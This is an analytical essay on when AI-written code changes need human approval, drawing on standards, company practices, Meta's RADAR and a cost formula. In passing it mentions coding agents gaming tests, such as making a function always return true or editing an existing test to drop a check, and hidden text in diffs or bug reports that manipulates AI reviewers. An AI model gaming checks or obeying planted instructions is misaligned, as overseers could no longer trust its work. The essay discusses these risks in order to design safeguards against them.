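A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), suggests that many companies have no settled rule for reviewing AI-generated code. Only 14 per cent of respondents said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for this, and 47 per cent said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. A person may still approve the code after the AI review, so the second figure doesn't measure how many organisations merge code without human approval.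 CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a problem.

The Claude Code team at Anthropic has described its process more fully. Claude writes about 90 per cent of the team's code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, gives the goal that most pull requests should merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. A change goes through these steps:

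1. Before the pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session.
2. The required automated checks run on the pull request, and a failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review also blocks the merge.
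4. A classifier, which sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to certain paths always need a person.
5. A merge queue runs the checks again with the latest main branch.
6. Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and the team then releases it gradually while the author and the engineer on call watch for problems.

The team has therefore openly dropped human approval for some of its changes but kept it for riskier ones. Wang describes this as moving most of the reading to machines rather than removing review. The list of paths that always need human approval is important because a classifier error could otherwise let a risky change through without a person reading it.

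The volume of code is driving this. Anthropic (2026) reports that merges into its main shared repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, having people review 30,000 changes a day would take 625 reviewers reading code for eight hours every day.

Between June and September, merged pull requests in Claude Code's own repository more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the approval tiers, because the team was also improving its AI reviewers and release process. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by 40 per cent, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The revert count also excludes faults that the team fixes with a later change.

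The team tracks the rates of reverts and incidents to check that saving reviewers' time doesn't lead to more repairs later. Those rates are a weaker measure of whether review still spreads knowledge of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase, and describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Few people could follow 50 revisions in a night, so a person who approves such a change in the morning has to rely on the agents' account of how it developed.

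### The March 2026 reports about Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes after several outages at its online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the report, quoted a briefing note for a meeting of engineers that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, adds that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on such changes.

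Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. The company described the meeting as a regular weekly review.

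The Financial Times had seen two versions of the meeting document. According to Fortune (2026), someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Managers may have considered a sign-off rule and dropped it, but this is speculation. Amazon's denial is specific, so the reported rule shouldn't be cited as Amazon's policy.

The wiki incident also shows that the wording of such a rule matters. A rule for AI-authored pull requests would not have applied, because no agent wrote the faulty change. A rule for all "AI-assisted" changes might have applied, but only if the engineer had mentioned where the advice came from.

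### Whether an AI reviewer can satisfy a standard

Customers and auditors use security standards to judge suppliers. Three prominent standards differ on whether an AI reviewer can replace a second person.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing that nobody has tampered with software on its way to users. In version 1.2, its Source track sets four levels for how a project manages its code. The first three cover version control, a reliable history and enforced rules. Only Level 4 requires code review. At that level, every change to a protected branch must be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer can't be one of the two.

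The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. A developer who submits an agent's code from their own account therefore needs one colleague's approval. If the agent submits it from a bot account, the uploader is not a person, so two people must review it. The developer who gave the agent the task can be one of them, provided they are authorised and actually review the change. Both people must agree to the final version, so an approval of an earlier diff isn't enough.

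The library project's configuration in the previous section requires only one person's approval for most changes. For Copilot's pull requests, that probably wouldn't meet Level 4 unless an auditor accepted the developer who assigned the task as the uploader. Requiring two approvals on those pull requests would remove the doubt, but the team would need two other reviewers because GitHub doesn't count that developer's own approval.

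Level 4 is meant to stop anyone from introducing a harmful change alone. An AI reviewer is a poor safeguard against that if the same developer can instruct both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it.

SLSA allows one exception, which lets an organisation have a "trusted robot" merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. Its examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating libraries, and programs that move code between repositories. A trusted robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no one acting alone can be allowed to influence its identity or codebase. A coding agent that takes any task a developer types seems a poor fit, because one person can determine what it writes without touching its codebase. SLSA doesn't address this case directly, though, and an agent restricted to one routine job would fit better.

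*Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2025), an early version of the rules from OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation, required "at least one non-author approval" before a merge, which an AI reviewer could arguably have given. The August 2026 version, *OSPS Baseline checklist* (2026), requires "at least one non-author human approval" at Level 3, the highest level. Level 1 requires the project to block direct commits to the main branch, and Level 2 adds automated tests, but neither requires a person to approve a change.

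The OpenSSF rule is easier to meet than SLSA's when a bot opens the pull request. The bot is the author on the code host, so the developer who assigned the task could count as the one non-author human. The checklist doesn't define "author" for code that an agent wrote at someone's request. A project that wants an independent reviewer should therefore exclude the requester in its own rules.

NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), the December draft of the US standards agency's Secure Software Development Framework, lets an organisation choose code review, in which "a person looks directly at the code", code analysis, in which tools find the problems, or both. The analysis may be fully automated. An AI reviewer is a tool in this sense, so an organisation could follow this part of the framework without a second person reviewing the code. The draft mentions approval by a code owner only as one example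 of how to protect code from unauthorised changes.

NIST had planned to finalise version 1.2 of the SSDF by 31 March 2026, but in May its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final. Organisations that cite version 1.2 should say they mean the draft.

Auditors often look for separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. For code, this usually means that the author of a change can't be its only approver. Whether an AI reviewer's approval counts depends on the wording of the company's control. Bashi AI's control required only approval from an account other than the author's, so an AI reviewer with its own account would satisfy it. A company that wants a person to approve changes should write "person" in the control, as OpenSSF now does with "human".

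### Who must approve what

| Rule | Who must approve or answer for an AI-written change | Can an AI take that person's place? |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | Nobody, because the project refuses AI-written code | No |
| Mastodon | The human contributor answers for it, and maintainers decide whether to merge | No |
| Rust-analyzer | A human contributor must understand it, and maintainers decide whether to merge | No |
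| Claude Code team | Nobody, one person or two, depending on risk, and always a person for certain paths | Yes, for the lowest-risk changes |
| Amazon | No special senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to the company | Not stated |
| SLSA 1.2, Level 4 | Two authorised people, one of whom may be the uploader | No, but a trusted robot can be exempt from the rule |
| OpenSSF baseline, Level 3 | One person other than the author | No |
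| NIST framework, draft 1.2 | Whoever the organisation chooses | Yes, if the organisation chooses automated analysis |

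## Deciding which AI-authored changes need a human's approval

If no standard or client sets a team's approval rule, the team has to choose its own. Engineers and researchers defend three options: a person approves every AI-authored change, a person approves only the riskier ones, or tests, AI review and monitoring replace human approval.

### A person approves every change

The best argument for universal approval is about deciding what belongs in the product, more than about catching bugs. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, endorses David Poll's view that review mainly answers the question "Should this be part of my product?" GitHub similarly argues that developers should stay in charge because AI reviewers fall short on design trade-offs, mentoring and whether to build a feature at all, although its product now lets administrators count Copilot's approvals. Greg Foster of the code-review company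 Graphite, whom Osmani quotes, does not expect AI agents ever to replace "an actual human engineer signing off on a pull request".

A rule without exceptions is also harder to erode. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, a developer describes a team that made human review optional but agreed to keep requesting it for riskier changes. Within a few weeks, under pressure to deliver, the team had stopped requesting it even for those.

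The main objection to requiring human approval is that people can't read this much code carefully, so approval becomes a formality. Ankit Jain, in *How to Kill the Code Review*, reports rubber-stamp approvals at every engineering organisation he has talked to. Osmani responds that agents should submit smaller changes. That could work for a small team, but not for one with thousands of merges a day.

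Requiring a person to approve a change also doesn't guarantee a second opinion. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that software authorised only 0.07 per cent of merges in its sample of agents' pull requests. But according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that opened the pull request also merged it in 77.5 per cent of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6 per cent of human ones.

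### Approval depends on risk

Supporters of the second position want reviewers to spend their limited time where it prevents the most harm. The Claude Code team, quoted by Willison (2026), calls "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) also recommends matching effort to risk. It points out that a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, so a reviewer who wants to be safe has to read them all.

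*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's RADAR system, the largest-scale attempt to merge low-risk changes without human review. RADAR first excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates the chance that the change will cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer must classify every part of the change as safe, for example as dead-code removal, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. If the reviewer detects any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. Bot-authored changes that pass these checks still wait for a set time, during which a person can reject them.

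RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 by the time of the paper. Its diffs were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures show that a large company can identify many changes that rarely cause trouble. Because RADAR selects the safest diffs, which should fail less often anyway, the lower rates are not evidence that human review adds nothing.

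Predictions of a change's risk will sometimes be wrong. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10 per cent of diffs and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. A flagged diff is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40 per cent of the harmful diffs are still unflagged. To limit this risk, Meta combines the score with other checks and loosens the threshold gradually. When it widened eligibility from the safest quarter of diffs to the safest half, it saw no rise in reverts or incidents, though it ran no statistical test of the change.

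### Automated checks replace human approval

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) presents the most extreme version of the third position. McCarthy's team at the security company StrongDM follows the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Ordinary tests were not enough because agents found shortcuts, such as making a function always return `true`. So the team describes complete user tasks in scenarios, often stored outside the codebase, and estimates how often the software would satisfy the user. It runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs.

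Others keep people involved without having them read diffs. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program, while several models review the code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a seven-engineer team at OpenAI where human review is optional because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team's product was an internal beta, where a mistake does less harm than in most released software.

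In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes the fullest argument that agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost, and that human review of AI-written code gives only the appearance of assurance. He contends that reviewers approve such code because it looks right and the tests pass. He also answers five objections.

| Objection | Monperrus's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
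| AI reviewers can miss defects and give no sign of doubt | Require several independent agents to agree, and train them to report uncertainty | In CRBugBench, three different models together caught no more bugs than three reviews by one model |
| An author and a reviewer from the same model family may share security blind spots | Use models that specialise in security | Such models score well on benchmarks, but that doesn't show that they miss different things |
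| Text hidden in a diff can manipulate an AI reviewer | Treat this as a major threat | Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists |
| Judging the design needs a person | Use design documents and separate architecture reviews | This suits large decisions, but nobody holds an architecture review for a second date parser |
| A named person must answer for any harm | Consider ethics when setting requirements and monitoring the product, and have agents refer risky changes to people | This depends on agents recognising which changes to refer |

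Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, whereas McCarthy's rule has no such exception. Monperrus therefore disagrees with the second position mostly about how many changes count as high-risk.

### A break-even rule

A team can compare what it expects to gain from a review with what the review costs. It should require approval when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

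Here p is the chance that a diff which passed its checks has a serious defect, d is the chance that a reviewer catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it before the merge, and c is the cost of review and delay.

Suppose that p is 5 per cent and d is 50 per cent. A review costs $70, made up of $50 for half an hour of a developer's time and $20 for the delay. The break-even loss is

$$L = \frac{c}{p \times d} = \frac{70}{0.05 \times 0.5} = 2800$$

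On these invented figures, requiring approval is worthwhile if a serious defect would cost more than $2,800. If the spreadsheet import stored wrong dates for 2,000 loans, and each took three minutes to correct at $30 an hour, the repair would cost $3,000, just enough to justify requiring approval. With 500 loans, the repair would cost $750, which would not be enough.

Better checks lower p, which raises the break-even point. If p falls to 1 per cent, the break-even point becomes $14,000. AI review lowers p too, but it may also lower d, because the bugs that remain are often ones people would miss as well. L should include only the harm that later safeguards would not prevent, so releasing a change to one library first makes approval less necessary.

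A careless approval is poor value. If a reviewer glances at the diff for a minute and catches 2 per cent of serious defects, the review still costs about $22, mostly because of the delay, and the break-even loss rises to $22,000.

No team will know these numbers precisely, but rough estimates are enough for most changes, since the possible loss from a broken login is thousands of times greater than that from a typo. For a change near the break-even point, it is reasonable either to require approval or to skip it.

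### Why small convention breaches add up

Judged one at a time, breaches of convention almost never justify a review. The duplicate date parser causes no loss on the day of the merge. Its costs come later, whenever someone has to find and update both parsers, and other contributors may copy it. The rule therefore needs a second term:

$$p\,d\,L + q\,e\,A > c$$

Here q is the chance that the diff breaks a convention the checks don't enforce, e is the chance that a reviewer notices the breach, and A is the total harm from leaving it in place.

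Suppose a duplicate costs $10 a month in extra work and lasts three years, so A is $360. If q is 30 per cent and e is 50 per cent, the expected benefit of a review is $54, less than its $70 cost. But if each duplicate leads on average to half of another copy with the same lifetime cost, A doubles to $720 and the expected benefit rises to $108, which is enough to justify the review.

Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, and that his team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per day. If that rate also held when the team was spending Fridays on cleanup, each pull request led to 20 to 30 minutes of cleanup, about as long as the review in the example.

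The team responded by writing its preferences into automated rules rather than requiring approval. One such rule is to use shared code instead of new helper functions. The team also set agents to find and repair violations. This lowers both q and A, and may be cheaper than human review for any convention that a program can check. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of a fully agent-written codebase will stay coherent over years.

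### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the value of having someone accountable for a change. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. A team that drops approval for a class of changes can at least name someone accountable for that class.

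Without human review, teammates also lose a chance to learn from each other. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) describes reviewing AI-written code full of unnecessary error handling. He could send his comments straight to the agent if he only wanted the code fixed. He comments on the pull request because the person who ran the agent didn't see the problem, and he wants them to agree on what good code looks like. A developer at Atomic Object found that without such exchanges, team members lost track of each other's work and found it harder to offer help, even though the AI reviewers caught bugs well. The loss was smaller on a later team whose members sat together.

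Reading some merged changes together each week could restore some of this shared knowledge. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off between speed and shared knowledge favourable at Meta for now, but warn that this may change as RADAR handles more diffs.

The expected-benefit calculation is unreliable for rare disasters. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million adds $500 to the expected benefit of review if review has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the loss, which is easily enough to justify it. An estimate of one in a million would add only $5 and reverse the decision, and a few hundred past merges are too few to show which estimate is right. The calculation also gives no extra weight to a loss that would close the company, beyond its dollar amount. The team should therefore require approval for any change that could cause such a loss, without doing the calculation.

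### From criteria to sample diffs

Developers can't estimate all the quantities in the formula for every pull request, but they can look for features that affect them.

| Criterion | Favours automatic merging | Favours approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Reverting the code undoes all the effects | The change can delete data, send messages or move money |
| Reach | It affects one internal page or a few test users | It affects every user or other teams' software |
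| Security or data exposure | None | Login, permissions, secrets or personal data |
| Public interfaces | Only internal code changes | Other people's programs rely on the function or format |
| Size | A reader can take it in at once | It covers many files or several purposes |
| Novelty | The team has accepted many changes like it | It introduces a new design, library or kind of task |
| Strength of the checks | They would fail if the change were wrong | The relevant tests are few, or the agent wrote them |
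| Named owner | Someone has agreed to repair it if it fails | Nobody has |

The first four mainly affect L. Size, novelty and the checks affect p. Size also affects d and c, because large diffs are slower and harder to review. Having an owner makes a quick repair more likely.

A team shouldn't add these features into a single score, because a short login change could then score low despite its security risk. A serious concern in any of the first four rows should be enough to require approval. *When the green check proves the wrong thing*, from the British engineering institution IET, similarly singles out payments, permissions, deletion, regulated data and anything customers can see. It also warns that teams lose credibility if they put every copy edit through the same heavy process.

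Six diffs from the library project could be sorted like this:

| Diff | Deciding feature | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a typo on a help page | Easy to undo and affects only help text | Automatic merge |
| Adds a test for `parse_date` and changes nothing else | Does not alter the program | Automatic merge |
| Makes the spreadsheet import store real dates | Wrong dates take hours to correct, and the project may already have the code | One approval |
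| Emails borrowers before books are due | Borrowers see the result, and nobody can recall an email | One approval |
| Deletes loan records after seven years | Permanent loss of personal data | Specialist approval from the person responsible for the data |
| Keeps users logged in for 30 days instead of 30 minutes | One line weakens the security of every account | Specialist approval from a security engineer |

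The shortest diffs in the table include both the safest change and one of the most dangerous. The second row covers only new tests because an agent that edits an existing test could remove the check that would have caught its mistake.

The agent that wrote a diff shouldn't decide what approval it needs. A script can decide this for most changes by file path, and a diff that matches no rule should need one approval. The code host should enforce these requirements, since an informal agreement can lapse quickly, as it did at Atomic Object's client.

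### Earning an exemption by audit

For a kind of change that starts with required approval, a team can collect evidence that it no longer needs it. It picks merged changes at random, and someone examines each one much more closely than in an ordinary review. If a share r of all such merges have serious defects, the chance that n audits find none is (1 − r)^n, assuming that the auditor catches every defect. The largest r that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean result satisfies

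$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean audits, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If p is 1 per cent in the earlier example, approval is worthwhile only if a defect would cost more than $14,000.

After 300 clean audits, the upper limit on the rate of serious defects is 1 per cent if auditors catch every such defect, but about 2 per cent if they catch only half. Even if they catch every one, finding a single serious defect among the 300 raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. The team should therefore decide the number of audits and define "serious" before it starts.

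Auditing 300 changes at $70 each costs $21,000, and careful audits would cost more. Meta's code-editing agent, RACER, merges about 3,000 diffs a week, so it could supply 300 in a day. A team with 20 similar changes a month would need 15 months to collect that many. But small teams don't need this evidence for changes that can do almost no harm. If the worst likely loss from a typo fix is $20, a $70 review isn't worth it even if every such diff is wrong.

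A new model resets the count because the audits measured the old model's mistakes. The new one may make fewer mistakes overall but more of a kind that the checks don't catch. The count also resets for a new type of task, since hundreds of clean documentation changes are little evidence of how well the model fixes bugs. Meta keeps a separate record for each of RACER's runbooks, which are preset instructions for one kind of change. A runbook qualifies only after 60 days with no incidents, few reverts, few rejections and a minimum number of merges. Meta can also permanently block a runbook that has caused an incident.

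AI companies release new models so often that a slow-moving team may never finish a count on one model before the next one arrives. It could keep an older model for the exempt work, or require approval again after each upgrade. Even a team that has finished its count should keep auditing a small random share of the exempt work, in case that work or the codebase has changed.

### The precedent of dependency updates

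Teams were merging automated dependency updates without review long before coding agents existed. Dependencies are the outside libraries that most programs rely on, and bots such as Dependabot and Renovate open a pull request when a new version of one appears. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, reports that such bots make updates 1.6 times as fast.

Many teams already decide which changes to merge automatically based on risk. Renovate's documentation recommends automatic merging for updates to tools that only developers use, such as linters, if the tests pass. For libraries in the released product, it recommends this only when test coverage is good. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* offers levels of automatic merging, which teams choose according to their confidence in their automated checks. Since August 2026, the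 default level has included minor version updates, which normally add features without breaking existing code.

Tests are a weaker safeguard for dependency updates than they seem. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) found a build or test check on 94 per cent of the Dependabot pull requests it studied, but notes that projects' tests often exercise their dependencies poorly. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) summarises a study in which Hejderup and Gousios put artificial faults into the dependencies of Java projects and found substantial gaps in what the tests caught. Some updates also need more than a new version number. *Update from Hell* (2026) identified 4,660 merged bot pull requests in which people had made non-trivial changes to code or tests.

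The worst failures have come from attackers. In 2021 GitHub declined to build automatic merging into Dependabot because it could spread a malicious package quickly, according to a reply reproduced in *No Auto Merge* (2021). Many projects added it themselves with scripts. On 31 March 2026, someone published a malicious version of axios, a popular JavaScript library. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that Dependabot updated the first public project five minutes later, and that at least 895 public repositories eventually took the malicious version. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests that GitGuardian could still examine. Projects merged 95 of those, including 50 that a bot merged without any human action. JHipster merged the malware within an hour of its release. The project's script held back only major version updates, and this was a minor one.

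An audit of past merges would not have predicted this. The 3/n rule assumes that future changes resemble past ones, but an attacker can exploit the trust that a good record creates. One bad release can then reach hundreds of projects. AI agents face a similar threat if strangers can influence their work, for instance by hiding instructions in a bug report. A team should be slower to exempt such work from human approval, however many clean audits it has.

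A short wait can help more than a quick approval. InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates* (2026) reports that since July 2026 Dependabot has delayed version updates by three days by default, so that others can find and remove malicious versions first. Security fixes are exempt. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says that most malicious versions of popular packages are caught within hours, but that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant. Waiting works only because other people use and inspect the same release. Nobody else is testing an agent's change to a private project, so a three-day wait achieves little unless somebody looks at the change.

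### Whether AI authorship should trigger approval

There are reasons to treat AI-written code more strictly. Reviewers often know a colleague's strengths and can ask them to explain an odd line, but JetBrains notes that they have neither advantage with a language model. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that agents' merges had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix.

A difference of that size has only a limited effect on which changes need approval. If p is 5 per cent for an agent, the same odds ratio gives about 3.1 per cent for a person, and the break-even loss rises from $2,800 to about $4,400. Authorship would affect the decision only for changes whose potential loss falls between those two amounts. It wouldn't affect the decision for a login change, which needs approval, or a typo fix, which doesn't.

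Authorship is also hard to establish. In his study of Bashi AI, Manji calls the other engineers' pull requests "unmarked" rather than human-written when they lack an agent marker, because those engineers used agents too. An approval rule that applies only to code labelled as AI-authored also gives people a reason to remove the label.

Meta mostly treats bots more leniently than people. By default, a person's diff must be among the safest 5 per cent to qualify for RADAR, while a bot's can be among the safest 20 per cent, or the safest 50 per cent if its runbook has a good record. Bots doing one narrow job are easier to assess than people doing many different ones, so this leniency shouldn't extend to an agent that takes any task.

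The practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues didn't treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change either. A team can apply the same risk rules to all code and still use authorship to decide which questions to ask. If a bot opens the pull request, the team should ask who will own the change. It should ask anyone who submits code from their own account whether they have read it.
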